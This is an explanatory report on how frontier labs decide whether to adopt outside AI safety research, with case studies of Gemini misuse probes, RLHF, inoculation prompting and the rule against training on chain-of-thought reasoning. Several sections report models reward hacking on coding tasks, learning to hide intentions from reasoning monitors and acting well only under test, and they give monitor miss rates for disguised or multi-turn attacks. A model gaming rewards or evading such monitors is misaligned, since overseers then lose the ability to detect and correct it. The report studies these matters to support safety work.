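# Will AI labs and AI Safety Institutes use safety research? The adoption assumption in theories of change

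## What is an adoption assumption?

AI safety research aims to keep advanced AI systems from causing serious harm, whether through misuse or by acting in ways nobody intended. Much of it happens outside the companies that build these systems, in universities, charities and small research groups. An adoption assumption is the premise that a named user will act on what these outside groups produce. The user is usually either a frontier lab, a company such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models, or an AI Safety Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI and studies its risks.

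A paper can make a model safer only if someone with access to that model applies the research, and the paper's authors rarely have that access.

### Adoption as a link in a chain

To funders and evaluators, a theory of change is a stated chain of steps from an activity to its intended outcome, together with the assumptions each step needs. In the *Magenta Book*, the UK government's guide to policy evaluation, the simplest chain runs from inputs (money and work) to outputs (what the project delivers), outcomes (early results) and impact (long-term results). An assumption about who will take up the intervention comes between outputs and outcomes. Further assumptions cover how those people will change their behaviour and what benefits or unwanted effects will follow.

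Suppose a university team invents a monitor, a program that reads each request sent to an AI model and flags the harmful ones, such as a request for help making a nerve agent. The inputs are two years of salaries and computing time. The output is the monitor, with a paper and the code. A lab then installs the monitor in front of its model and blocks what it flags, and fewer people get help with weapons. The team controls the inputs and the output, but the later steps depend on people at the lab.

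The quality of the research and its adoption are separate links, and the chain breaks if either one does. A monitor that catches nearly every dangerous request prevents nothing while it sits unused in a public code repository. A bad monitor that a lab does install also prevents little, and it could do damage if managers trust it enough to release a model they would otherwise have held back. A simple product shows how the links combine:

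P(harm falls because of the monitor) = P(it works) × P(a lab deploys it, given that it works) × P(harm falls, given both)

If, for illustration, the three chances are 80%, 10% and 50%, the whole chain succeeds 4% of the time. Making the monitor certain to work raises that only to 5%, while raising the chance of deployment from 10% to 30% raises it to 12%. Improving the monitor also makes deployment somewhat more likely, since a lab can more easily accept a monitor with fewer false alarms. But labs consider more than quality when they choose a safety technique, and a team that improves only the monitor soon has little left to gain.

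The formula also leaves out the counterfactual, or what would have happened without the project. If the lab was about to finish an equally good monitor of its own, deploying the university team's monitor changed very little.

The UK government guide recommends writing out the "negative programme theory", which is all the reasons why the causal steps might not happen. For the monitor, these might be that the lab already has something similar, that the monitor would cause a delay customers would notice, or that nobody at the lab reads the paper. Researchers can think through most of these reasons before the project starts, when it is still easy to choose a different project.

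### Two kinds of user

A frontier lab can change its models directly. Its staff choose the training data, decide which checks run on requests and answers, and decide when to release. But "the lab" is an imprecise name for the user of the research. An outside researcher more often talks to the lab's safety team, who research safety and propose measures to the colleagues who train and serve the models. The safety team may love the monitor but fail to persuade the people who run the product to use it.

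AI Safety Institutes mostly test models, advise governments and companies, and fund research. The British institute became the AI Security Institute in February 2025. Kyle (2025), the minister responsible, thought the new name better suited its focus on risks with security implications. Ministers promised Parliament that the institute would take a leading role in testing models, open or closed, and would share its research with allies (Parallel Parliament, 2025). In June 2025, the US Commerce Secretary announced that the American institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The centre is part of NIST, the US standards agency, which describes it as industry's main point of contact in government for testing and collaborative research (NIST, 2025).

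An AI Safety Institute can test a lab's model but can't alter it. If the British institute takes up the monitor, hires people to try to fool it, and publishes what they find, chatbot users are no safer until a lab acts on the findings. Adoption by an institute therefore tends to add a step to the theory of change. That step may be worth adding if a lab's managers listen more readily to government testers than to a university team they have never met. The institute is also a natural user of some research outputs. For example, a better evaluation, meaning a structured test of what a model can do or tends to do, helps the institute with work it already does.

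### Five levels of use

"The lab uses our work" can mean that one engineer has read the abstract, or that the work protects every conversation customers have with the lab's models. This report distinguishes such claims by sorting them into five levels of use.

| Level | What it means for the monitor | What an outsider might see |
|---|---|---|
| Known | Staff at the lab have read the paper | A citation or a conversation |
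| Tried | Staff have run the monitor on a sample of requests | Often nothing, unless the lab publishes the trial |
| Used internally | Lab researchers run it regularly in their experiments | A mention in the lab's own research |
| In production use | It screens requests to models that customers or the lab's staff rely on | A description in the system card, the document in which a lab reports a model's tests and safeguards at release |
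| Changing a decision | Managers delay, restrict or approve a release because of it | The lab's account of why it decided as it did |

The first four levels roughly build on one another. The fifth is somewhat separate, because research can change a decision without being used in production. An evaluation run only once might persuade managers to postpone a launch. Conversely, a monitor could screen requests for a year without changing anyone's view of whether the model should be sold.

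Scholars of research use have built similar ladders. In *Climbing the Ladder of Research Utilization*, Landry, Amara and Lamari (2001) analysed a 1998 postal survey of 1,129 Canadian scholars in six social science disciplines. Their ladder has six rungs: the researcher sends results to practitioners, who then read and understand them, cite them, try to adopt them, let them influence a choice, and apply them. The main barrier was the first rung, sending practitioners any results at all. This finding probably carries over badly to AI safety. Frontier labs are few and easy to find, and any researcher can email them. Reading a paper also takes a lab far less work than rebuilding part of a system that serves millions of people, so the main barrier probably comes at a later rung.

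The Canadian figures are also limited because Landry and colleagues asked the researchers, who had good reason to overestimate their own influence. In AI, a claim of use is stronger when it comes from the user, such as when a lab names the monitor in a system card. It is weaker when the inventors report that the lab is running their code. It is weaker still when an outsider infers use because the lab's monitor resembles the inventors', since two teams can arrive at similar designs independently.

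It is also possible to make the opposite mistake and overlook research that is being used. The William T. Grant Foundation's *Studying the Use of Research Evidence in Policy and Practice* (2015) gives the example of a school district that adopts a research-based curriculum without knowing that the research exists. Similarly, a lab engineer could take the monitor's design from a shared software library without knowing about the research behind it, and the inventors would never hear of it.

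### Instrumental, conceptual and symbolic use

The levels measure how far a piece of research has got, but not what people do with it when it arrives. The older literature on governments and social science helps with that question. Its classic text is a 1979 article by Carol Weiss, an American scholar of evaluation. According to the summary in AcaWiki's *The Many Meanings of Research Utilization*, Weiss described seven models of how research reaches policy. A shorter division into instrumental, conceptual and symbolic use is now common. It has several sources, and Landry and colleagues cite work from 1978 and 1982 for conceptual and symbolic use.

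Instrumental use, the kind most people have in mind, means applying a finding directly to a decision. For example, a lab might learn from an outside study that its monitor misses dangerous requests when users split them across several messages, and then have the monitor read the whole conversation.

In conceptual use, research changes how people think about a problem without settling a particular decision. For example, lab staff might read outside work on models that behave well only when a situation looks like a test, and then give less weight to good test results, even if they don't change any tests right away.

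Symbolic use means citing research to justify a decision that the research did not influence. For example, managers might set a launch date and later cite the monitor's published accuracy to defend it.

*Using Science as Evidence in Public Policy* (National Research Council, 2012) credits Weiss with a four-part version that includes imposed use, where a mandate requires people to apply research. A law requiring labs to run monitors would be an example.

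The kind of use doesn't determine the level of adoption, which can make successes hard to count. A lab could put the monitor into production for symbolic reasons and set its threshold so high that it blocks almost nothing, but from outside this would look like full adoption. Conceptual use might never get past "known" on the ladder but still matter more than a deployed tool. Weiss believed that most social research influenced policy this way, as ideas slowly spread among officials and the informed public, though she warned that wrong ideas spread just as well.

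The National Research Council committee cautions that the kinds of use overlap in practice and that users themselves would struggle to say which kind they were engaged in. The committee is also less scornful of symbolic use than many scientists are. Once officials argue from evidence, their opponents find it harder to ignore the evidence or leave it unchallenged. Similarly, if a lab quotes an accuracy figure for the monitor, its critics could check it.

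Weiss was sceptical about direct, instrumental use. She argued that commissioned research could settle a policy only if many conditions held at once. There had to be a well-defined decision, people with the authority to make it, and an answer that depended at least partly on information. The findings had to be clear and well supported, reach those people while they were still deciding, and not conflict with strong political interests. She called the view that this happens routinely "wildly optimistic".

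How much of this applies to AI safety depends on the type of research output. Weiss was writing about social science, and part of her argument was that it seldom produces technology that others can copy. A monitor is such a technology, so this reason for pessimism applies less to it than to a policy proposal or a finding about risk. Her conditions about timing and interests apply to all three. A monitor released a week after a lab has rebuilt its safeguards comes too late to influence the rebuild, however good the code.

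### How researchers have stated the assumption

Few project plans state the assumption explicitly. An early and unusually clear exception is *AMA* (Christiano, 2021), a question-and-answer session on an online forum. Paul Christiano had recently left OpenAI and started the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit that studies how to make AI systems pursue what people intend. He said the centre's first projects would look for algorithmic ideas that worked well in practice, that labs could adopt immediately, and that would leave everyone better placed for later, harder problems.

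He treated adoption as a separate step with its own methods. He was "reasonably optimistic" about getting successful research used through publication, conversations with people at labs, consulting on implementation, and advice to those pressing labs to take the problem seriously. He also hoped that concrete advice could become recognized as best practice, which would give labs a reason to follow it if they wanted to look responsible to their employees, funders, critics or competitors. This second route assumes less, since a lab's leaders need to care only about how they look and not about the underlying problem, but it also makes symbolic use more likely.

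Christiano also had a fallback. If adoption proved hard, researchers would at least have a proposal they could agree to advocate, and serious labs would know what to do. This whole forecast came from someone who knew one lab from the inside, so it is good evidence of what a leading researcher assumed in 2021 but little evidence of whether labs would adopt such a proposal.

Four years later, in the forum post *15 Levers to Influence Frontier AI Companies* (26 September), Wehner (2025) stated the general claim that in most cases, an intervention to make AI safer has to influence the developers. The post lists ways of doing so, such as taking a job at a company, suing it, insuring it, investing in it or changing what its customers demand. The monitor belongs under "build something for them", where Wehner advises builders that usage is the goal, so they should spend significant effort on making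 sure the companies know about the tool and on possible implementation.

The claim that research must influence developers is broader than the claim that developers will choose to adopt it, because a regulator or a court can also influence an unwilling lab. A team that says its work "goes through the labs" may therefore be relying on a lab's goodwill, its self-interest, or someone else's power to compel it, and these can fail for different reasons. Wehner says the post reflects one day's thought and no analysis of effectiveness, so it is more useful as a list of options than as evidence that any of them works.

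Wehner also names exceptions. Some work aims to make society more resilient to the changes AI brings, such as the gradual loss of human influence as AI systems take over economic and political roles. Other work tries to get organisations that only deploy AI, such as hospitals or banks, to do so responsibly. Neither needs a frontier lab to adopt anything. Governments might also end up running the leading AI projects, in which case today's companies would be the wrong users to plan for.

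These exceptions don't depend on adoption by labs, but most still depend on adoption by someone else. If, instead of a monitor, the university team designed a better way for DNA suppliers to screen orders for dangerous sequences, it wouldn't need OpenAI to use its work, but it would still need the suppliers to install the new screening method.

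## What does a lab weigh before it uses a safety technique?

Even if a few people at a lab have read the university team's paper and believe the monitor works, someone still has to decide whether running it is worth the trouble.

### Pressure against inconvenience

In October 2021, staff of Redwood Research took questions on an online forum. Redwood is a non-profit in Berkeley that tries to make theoretical ideas for aligning AI (getting it to do what people intend) work in practice. One reader asked them to imagine that it was 2035 and Redwood had built tools that made the best models far less dangerous with hardly any loss in performance, but too few of the richest labs were using them. The reader asked what had happened.

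Buck Shlegeris (2021), then Redwood's chief technology officer, proposed what he called a simple model in *We're Redwood Research, we do applied alignment research, AMA*. In this model, labs build aligned systems if the pressure to use sufficiently reliable techniques is greater than the inconvenience. He named a lab's leaders and employees among the sources of pressure, and he thought pressure of this kind already leads companies to spend money on animal welfare, the environment and diversity.

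The inconveniences on Shlegeris's list would remain even if a technique made the model no worse and no harder to train. A technique might need unfamiliar tools. His deliberately silly example was an aligned AI whose training code had to be in Haskell, a programming language less prone to bugs than the usual Python. Machine learning isn't fundamentally harder in Haskell, but the existing libraries are in Python, and a lab would be extremely reluctant to do the annoying work of switching. A technique might also have more components, or require things the lab's staff are bad at. Shlegeris had the impression that machine learning researchers disliked dealing with human labellers and so underused methods that rely on them. A technique might also require an independent red team (people whose job is to break the system) and managers who take the team's warnings seriously.

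On this view, a good technique can go unused for three reasons. The first is that the lab doesn't care. Shlegeris would have been "kind of surprised" by that, since he thought people worried about AI could persuade basically any existing lab to do fairly easy things. The second is that the lab cares somewhat, but the technique is too inconvenient. The third is that the technique isn't competitive, meaning that a lab using it would end up with a worse or more expensive model than its rivals. Even heavy pressure might not make a lab accept that, although enough pressure could in principle make the whole world accept it.

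Redwood chose to work on the second failure by making techniques easier for labs to adopt, rather than by increasing the pressure to adopt them. Its researchers would try a technique on a small scale, sort out the practical problems, and be available to help any lab that wanted it. Shlegeris imagined the field repeating this every year on the most capable systems available, like a fire drill, so that a lab about to build something really dangerous could hire people who had practised. He guessed that maybe 30% of the risk from AI accidents came from cases where researchers had more or less solved the problem in time but the labs didn't use the solution. He gave no calculation for this figure, so it can be read as a sign of how seriously he took the problem, but not as a measurement of its size.

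The model is useful for sorting failures but weaker as an explanation, because there are no units for pressure or inconvenience. If a lab adopts the monitor, we can always conclude that the pressure was greater than the inconvenience, and if it doesn't, we can conclude the reverse. The model can predict a lab's decision only when someone can estimate both pressure and inconvenience beforehand.

The model also leaves unclear what counts as "sufficiently reliable". A lab under heavy pressure to be safe could still turn down a good monitor because its staff don't trust the evidence, particularly if the inventors tested the monitor only on a small AI model. The model also ignores timing, though a technique that takes a year to install won't help a lab respond to pressure that lasts a month. And it gives each lab a single threshold, even though the safety team and the people who run the product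 may have different ones.

### Who decides

Neel Nanda, who runs a Google DeepMind team that studies what goes on inside AI models, has worked on this last difficulty. By 2025, part of his team had started building safety tools for models that customers use. Rob Wiblin interviewed him that July for 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation.

Nanda was describing decision-making in large organisations generally, not at DeepMind specifically. Once a firm has more than about a thousand people, he said, nobody can know everything that happens there, so its leaders delegate. Some people can approve proposals, while others are responsible for a particular interest, such as the product's speed, and speak up when a proposal threatens it. If they disagree, the question goes to increasingly senior people until someone can settle it. Anyone who expects the firm to behave like "a single, perfectly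 coherent entity" will make wrong predictions.

Nanda thinks companies are far from efficient markets, though he once half-expected them to be already taking any safety measure that would make money and to allow no others. Financial markets are full of people whose job is to spot missed opportunities, but companies generally employ no one to do that across the firm, least of all for safety. Machine learning staff also tend to fix the problems in front of them and distrust predictions about later ones, which Nanda considers reasonable in many contexts. As a result, some measures that nobody opposes take a very long time, or never happen, unless a safety team pushes them through. Redwood's model doesn't account well for these cases, because the inconvenience is small and the work stalls only because it isn't anyone's job.

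For techniques that might go into a frontier model, Nanda told 80,000 Hours that the people who decide care about four things:

- Effectiveness: does the technique solve the problem, and is it a problem they care about?
- Side effects: how much does it damage the model's performance for ordinary users?
- Running cost: how much more expensive does the model become to run?
- Implementation cost: how much work does it take to build the technique into the existing system, and how many people have to agree?

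The last three items together fairly describe the alignment tax, a common name for the lost performance or extra money, time or effort that comes with using a safety measure. Researchers often discuss the tax as if it were mostly lost performance or extra computing. Nanda thinks people often forget the fourth item.

He explained it with two examples. The first is a classifier, a program that checks the model's output and flags anything harmful. The second is a hypothetical "Golden Rule Gemini". Anthropic researchers once made their model Claude constantly mention the Golden Gate Bridge by turning up an internal pattern that represented the bridge. Nanda imagined Google's engineers finding Gemini's pattern for being ethical and doing the same with it.

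Golden Rule Gemini takes far less compute to run than a good text classifier. Its extra arithmetic is a minuscule fraction of what the model already does, whereas the classifier may be a second large language model that reads every answer. However, Golden Rule Gemini is much harder to implement. Engineers can add a classifier without touching the model's internal computation, but Golden Rule Gemini would interrupt a long chain of calculations that they have carefully optimised for speed. Many other people at the company use the same code, and each has to work out whether the change affects them. Some will resist because it might break their own work, and others because they suspect that checking will waste their time. A university researcher who tries the same technique on an open model, where speed hardly matters, will have none of these problems.

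Suppose, for illustration, that each team whose consent a technique needs has a 90% chance of agreeing, and that the teams decide independently. Two teams would both agree 81% of the time, but ten teams would all agree only 35% of the time. The true figures would be different, because real teams influence one another and a senior manager can overrule them. Still, a technique that needs two teams' consent has a clear advantage over an equally effective one that needs ten.

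This is why Nanda looks for colleagues who want the same technique for their own reasons, even ones that have little to do with safety. One of his examples is a tool that reads the working notes a model writes before it answers. A product team might want it today to catch the model cheating on its tasks. Once it is running, a safety team can ask for a small addition that looks for signs of sabotage, which is much easier to get than a whole new component. By then the lab also has data on how the tool behaves, and engineers have had time to make it cheaper to run. Something similar had already happened at Google DeepMind, where Arthur Conmy, who runs the applied part of Nanda's team, had helped build safeguards that read a production model's internals to catch fairly low-stakes violations of its rules. To build them, engineers had to solve awkward problems in the serving code, and later projects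 could reuse the solutions.

Finished code helps for a similar reason. A busy engineering team can review and accept a change much faster than it can build one from a paper. Nanda's advice to outside researchers starts from the fact that lab staff can write that code and most outsiders can't.

Wiblin put it to Nanda that a lab might have built a technique anyway if the best way to get it into a product is to make it useful there. Nanda agreed that people at a company will try to fix a problem once it starts causing trouble, but said they will rush and use the standard fix, which is to add more training examples of good behaviour. That often works, though he doubts it would work on a model that deceives its users, and he wants other tools to be ready and familiar before anyone needs them. On this view, early safety work is valuable because it changes which fix the lab uses and how well tested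 that fix is.

### The arithmetic of false alarms

Nanda says that papers often don't check a technique's side effects, and a monitor that looks excellent in a paper can be unusable in a product.

An imaginary lab's models receive 100 million prompts a day, 100 of them harmful. The university team's monitor catches 90% of the harmful prompts and wrongly flags 0.1% of the harmless ones.

True alarms: 100 × 90% = 90

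False alarms: 99,999,900 × 0.1% ≈ 100,000

Only about one alarm in 1,100 is true. If the lab blocks everything the monitor flags, it refuses 100,000 harmless prompts every day to stop 90 harmful ones. Catching every harmful prompt would add only ten true alarms a day, while cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.01% would spare 90,000 harmless prompts. For true alarms to match false ones, the monitor would have to flag fewer than one harmless prompt in a million.

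A second check makes the first monitor's false alarms much less harmful. The monitor passes the 100,090 prompts it flags to something slower and more accurate, such as a large language model instructed to judge whether each request is harmful, instead of blocking them. That model has to read only 0.1% of the traffic. If it confirms 90% of the real attacks and 1% of the false alarms, the lab is left with 81 true alarms and about 1,000 false ones, so one alarm in 13 is real. The lab now misses 19 harmful prompts a day, up from 10. It can catch some of these by setting the first monitor to flag more prompts, since a false alarm at that stage uses a little computing time but doesn't upset a customer. The second check helps less if it makes the same mistakes as the first, such as when both flag a security lecturer's homework question as an attack.

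### The Gemini probes

In January 2026, Google DeepMind published a detailed case to compare with Nanda's account. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor for prompts that ask Gemini, Google's main AI model, for help with cyberattacks. The paper puts numbers on the four criteria, but it can't confirm them independently because Nanda and Conmy are two of its seven authors.

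The monitor is a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal numbers instead of its text. As Gemini processes a prompt, it computes a long list of these numbers for each token (a word or part of a word). It does this with or without a probe, so the only extra computation is running the probe. A probe probably falls between Nanda's two examples in how hard it is to implement. Engineers have to get the numbers out of the serving code, but they don't have to change what the model computes.

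A monitor raises an alarm when its score passes a threshold. To set that threshold, Kramár and colleagues had to decide how bad each kind of mistake was. They gave a false alarm on an ordinary prompt a weight of 50, a missed attack a weight of 5, and a false alarm on a harmless prompt about cybersecurity a weight of 2. They explained that real attacks are very rare and that they wanted almost never to flag ordinary users, but could accept an occasional mistake about a security professional. In an earlier version, a missed attack had a weight of only 1. With that weight, the type of probe they eventually selected flagged 0.2% of ordinary short prompts and missed 17% of short attacks. The team thought this missed too much and raised the weight to 5, after which the same type of probe flagged 0.7% and missed 9%. At the imaginary lab with 100 million prompts a day, 0.7% would mean 700,000 false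 alarms a day.

The biggest technical problem was prompt length. Gemini accepts prompts of about a million tokens, long enough to hold several software projects, but the team wanted to train on short prompts because long ones take so much more compute. To test the probes on long prompts, they buried harmful and harmless requests in large amounts of public code. The simplest probe averages a score for each token, so one harmful sentence barely changes the result among hundreds of thousands of harmless tokens. An attention probe, which learns to give some tokens more weight, had nearly the same trouble. Using the highest scores instead of an average let the probe find the buried attacks, but in that much code something harmless nearly always looks suspicious. As a compromise, the team selected a probe that takes a weighted average over each run of ten tokens and uses the highest result.

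| Monitor | False alarms, ordinary short prompts | False alarms, very long prompts | Missed attacks, short prompts | Missed attacks, very long prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple averaging probe | 1.1% | 0.5% | 13.7% | 99.1% |
| Attention probe | 0.3% | 0.0% | 10.0% | 87.9% |
| Attention probe using highest scores | 1.9% | 44.0% | 8.4% | 0.0% |
| Selected probe | 0.7% | 1.2% | 8.6% | 3.0% |
| Attention probe with training on long prompts | 0.6% | 1.2% | 9.4% | 1.3% |
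| Gemini 2.5 Flash as the monitor | 0.3% | 0.7% | 8.6% | 6.1% |

The attention probe would have looked like a good choice in a paper that tested only short prompts, but in production it would have missed most attacks hidden in long documents. Training on long prompts also fixed the problem, but the data didn't fit in the chips' memory and training cost 22 times as much.

The selected probe was only moderately effective. It missed 26% of attacks spread over several turns of conversation and 42% of those that another AI model had disguised as part of a story. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a full language model that the team tested as a monitor, missed 14% and 21% respectively. Flash's overall weighted error was also slightly lower, at 2.0% against the probe's 2.6%, though the uncertainty is wide. Kramár and colleagues acknowledge that their techniques do little against attackers who adapt to the defence.

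The case for the probe therefore rests mostly on its running cost, which is less than one ten-thousandth of a language model's. According to Wiblin's notes on the interview with Nanda, probes had beaten more complex ways of reading a model's internals, but a language model that reads the text is harder to beat. One of the people who worked on the Gemini probes concedes in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, an online essay with discussion, that most classification jobs should go to a language model, and puts efficiency first among the exceptions.

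The team got the best results by combining the two. The probe flags or clears the clear-cut prompts itself and passes the uncertain ones to Flash. This made slightly fewer errors than Flash alone at roughly a fiftieth of the cost, although the uncertainty ranges mostly overlap. Kramár and colleagues report that 8% of prompts go to Flash in one place and about 3% in another. Their setup differs slightly from the imaginary lab's second check, because the prompts with the most decisive probe scores aren't sent to Flash, so it can't correct the false alarms among them.

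Google did put probes into production, and Kramár and colleagues write that their findings "informed the successful deployment" in versions of Gemini that the public uses. This is Google's own account, but the researchers don't name the type of probe Google deployed, or say whether Flash reviews the uncertain cases or what happens to a prompt that raises an alarm. The error rates in the table may therefore not be those of the deployed system.

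The acknowledgements give some idea of how much work implementation took. They name 15 people at Google who added probes to the production system, more than twice the number of authors. An outside group with the same probe would also have needed those engineers, and would have had to persuade their managers from outside the company.

Nanda's interview covers the other side of Redwood's inequality, which the paper leaves out. Google DeepMind has a frontier safety framework, a published policy that ties safeguards to levels of dangerous capability. Before the interview, Gemini 2.5 Pro had reached the framework's early warning level for help with cyberattacks, and the company had said it would have safeguards in place by the time a model reached the next threshold. Nanda told 80,000 Hours that this produced "a lot of energy and interest" in having them ready. He calls such thresholds "managed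 crises" because they create urgency without an actual disaster. This urgency may have helped get Google's probes deployed. That is a plausible inference, since the probes target the same danger and the events were only months apart, but nobody has published an account of why Google approved them. A team with an equally good probe for a danger outside the framework would have needed much the same engineering work, without a deadline to help get it done.

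## Which safety research have labs taken up?

Google employees invented the Gemini probes and other Google employees installed them, so the case is weak evidence about whether a lab would do the same with outsiders' research. At least five other kinds of safety research have reached frontier labs, some from outside: a training method, a trick for writing training prompts, a rule about what labs shouldn't train on, testing by independent groups, and a type of company policy. For each, it matters who did the research, how it got into the lab, how long that took, and whether the lab would have done the same thing anyway, though this last question always involves some guesswork.

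### Reinforcement learning from human feedback

Reinforcement learning trains a model by scoring what it does and making high-scoring behaviour more likely. Nobody can write a formula for whether an answer is helpful or honest, so in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers. A second model learns to predict which answer people would prefer, and its predictions serve as the score.

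In June 2017, Paul Christiano, Jan Leike and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind published *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, the version of reinforcement learning from human feedback that labs later built on. They wanted to train systems to pursue goals that people can recognise but can't easily specify. One of their simulated robots learned to do a backflip from about 900 human judgements.

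OpenAI later applied the method to its language model GPT-3 and called the resulting models InstructGPT. In January 2022, after more than a year of customer trials, it made them the default for anyone building on its technology. OpenAI's paid raters preferred answers from an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to those from the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. RLHF also took less than 2% of the computing used to train GPT-3.

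InstructGPT lost some ability on academic tests, though OpenAI reduced the loss by mixing ordinary text back into the training. For most customers, the alignment tax was negative, because the safety method gave them a better product. OpenAI trained ChatGPT in much the same way, and ChatGPT's success at the end of 2022 gave every other lab a commercial reason to copy the method.

RLHF therefore reached full production use about three and a half years after the 2017 paper, if we count the customer trial, and it stayed there. Anthropic later reported that the vast majority of Claude 4's alignment training was still standard RLHF on chat conversations. Even complete adoption of a technique can leave a good deal of the harm in place. Anthropic's models still sometimes misbehaved when they worked as agents, taking actions over many steps. The company had suspected that its own rewards might be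 encouraging this, but it now believes that most of the misbehaviour came from the model's original training on text, and that the later training did too little to discourage it.

The labs' own staff invented RLHF. If they hadn't, companies trying to sell language models would have had a strong motive to find something similar. The labs' use of RLHF is good evidence that they will use safety research that improves their products, but weak evidence about whether they will use outside research or techniques whose benefits customers can't see.

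### Inoculation prompting

In October 2025, two teams published papers with the main title *Inoculation Prompting*, on a new method for dealing with flawed training examples. Suppose a lab fine-tunes a model (trains it further) on solved programming exercises, and some of the solutions cheat by returning the one value that the test checks for. This cheating is an example of reward hacking, or scoring well without doing the task, and the model will learn to do it. Finding and correcting every bad example may take too much work.

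Inoculation prompting changes the instructions in the training exercises but keeps the bad solutions. In each exercise, the lab adds a line asking for code that passes the given test and fails on everything else. When the lab later removes the line, the model cheats less than it would have after ordinary training. A plausible explanation is that the model already cheats when told to, so it doesn't have to change much to match the training examples, and training affects its general habits less.

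In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, on maths answers written in Spanish and in capital letters. When they added "You always speak in Spanish" to the training examples, the model afterwards answered in English, though often still in capitals. They also tested the method on emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on something narrow, such as insecure code, becomes malicious in general. Adding "You are a malicious, evil assistant" during training greatly reduced the general malice with three datasets, though the models still learned the narrow habit.

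In *Inoculation Prompting*, the other team (Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues, 2025) tested the method on smaller open models in four settings: cheating on code, relying on a misleading shortcut when rating restaurant reviews, agreeing with users' wrong answers in maths, and writing toxic replies on a debating forum. In the coding test, they trained a model entirely on solutions that cheated. With two of their four inoculation prompts, the model wrote more correct solutions after training than before, probably because it still learned to follow instructions and write valid code.

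The method can be sensitive to wording. In the maths setting, telling the model to "behave" as if the user's solution was correct worked, but telling it to "respond" as if it was correct worked much less well. Wichers and colleagues suggest testing candidate prompts on the model before training and choosing the one that produces the most bad behaviour. In four of five cases, the amount of bad behaviour a prompt produced in this test correlated with its later success, with correlations between 0.57 and 0.90. In the fifth, the model ignored the prompts before training, so the test couldn't rank them. In a summary of the work, they added that a lab must know in advance which behaviour it wants to prevent, and that the method sometimes made models more willing to obey harmful requests.

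The technique is very convenient for lab engineers. Tan and colleagues point out that it needs no extra data, no new training objective and no changes to the model's internals. It also adds nothing to running costs, because customers' prompts stay the same.

It also had close ties to at least one lab. Wichers and Ebtekar did the work in a fellowship programme run by Anthropic, and two of their co-authors were Anthropic employees. Others came from Redwood Research and from MATS, a programme that pairs new safety researchers with mentors. Tan's team was less closely connected to Anthropic, with members at University College London, McGill University, the Center on Long-Term Risk (a non-profit research group) and the British AI Security Institute.

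By November 2025, Anthropic was using inoculation prompting to train Claude, according to The Decoder, a technology news site. The method had therefore reached production use within weeks of the papers' publication, or possibly before it. In April 2026, Anthropic confirmed this kind of use in its risk report on Claude Mythos Preview, which lists inoculation prompting as a "backup mitigation" against bad habits that spread beyond the training tasks. Anthropic's main defences were checking the tasks for loopholes before training and monitoring the model's behaviour during training.

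Anthropic would almost certainly have had the method without Tan's team, because its own fellows developed it at the same time. Wichers and colleagues credit Tan's team with the name and mention a third group that had used a similar approach during reinforcement learning. The outside work may still have helped Anthropic as an independent check, but no public evidence shows how much.

Later tests found problems. When Anthropic tried its training monitor on known reward hacks, the monitor missed one because an inoculation prompt had described the hack as permissible. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) reported a more serious problem. The study trained eight copies of GPT-4.1 on insecure code with the "malicious, evil" prompt. Some harmless prompts unlike the training prompt still caused substantial misalignment in these models, but not in untrained models or models trained on secure code. Tan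 and colleagues had seen signs of this in their own models. The problem may be much smaller in Claude, because every example in the 2026 study's training data was inoculated insecure code, which is far worse than anything a lab would choose to train on. But adoption took only weeks, which left little time to find such problems, and the technique was in production before anyone had published a thorough test of this weakness.

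### The norm against training on written reasoning

Many recent models write out their reasoning, often called a chain of thought, before they answer, and safety staff find it useful to read. OpenAI found that a model about to cheat on a programming task often explicitly wrote that it would, with phrases such as "Let's hack", and that a second model could read the reasoning and flag the cheating.

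OpenAI warned against training the model not to think such things. Under strong pressure of this kind, a model can learn to hide its intentions and keep misbehaving, and the lab can then no longer detect the problem by reading the model's reasoning. The safest rule is therefore to keep the reasoning away from the graders that score the model during training. This research mostly produced advice, which a lab adopts by refraining from this kind of training.

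OpenAI gave its warning some months before *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (July 2025), a position paper by researchers from competing labs and elsewhere. The paper presents readable reasoning as a valuable but imperfect opportunity for safety, since models don't write down everything that influences them. OpenAI already held this view, so the paper can't have given it the idea. The paper more likely helped by showing each lab that its competitors' researchers agreed, which matters if a lab worries that it alone will give up a convenient way of improving its models.

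OpenAI monitors its models' reasoning, which *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* lists among the company's layers of defence. The system cards of several earlier OpenAI models also include results on how readable the models' reasoning is, and OpenAI has released many of the tests so that other labs can run them.

Labs have found the rule harder to follow than to agree with. OpenAI and Anthropic have both disclosed that graders saw the reasoning of models the companies later released.

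| Models | Share of training attempts affected | Cause, where known |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | Not stated | Unclear priorities about whether to avoid it |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (earlier error) | Under 0.01%, mostly near the end of training | Technical error |
| Claude Mythos Preview (the same error also affected Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6) | About 8% | Technical error |
| Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | At least 2.7% | Accidental leak |
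| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 1.5% | Accidental grading |

The first two rows come from Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, which draws on Anthropic's documents. The 8% figure is from Anthropic's April 2026 report, according to which the error affected office work, computer use and a small set of science tasks. The 2.7% figure is from an August report by Anthropic, as covered in a news article published on Webull. According to the article, new controls should bring the share below 0.1%.

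Redwood guesses that many groups at Anthropic were building training tasks, any of them could make this mistake, and nobody was responsible for checking them all. It calls this wild speculation, but it fits Neel Nanda's remark that useful work stalls in large companies when it isn't anyone's job. Redwood also estimates that noticing the 8% error would have taken a few hours, and that one person could have built a fairly reliable safeguard in a couple of weeks. Anthropic's case for the safety of its models didn't rely much on readable reasoning, so protecting that readability was not a top priority. On this account, a lab can accept a rule that takes little work to follow and still break it for months because other safety work comes first.

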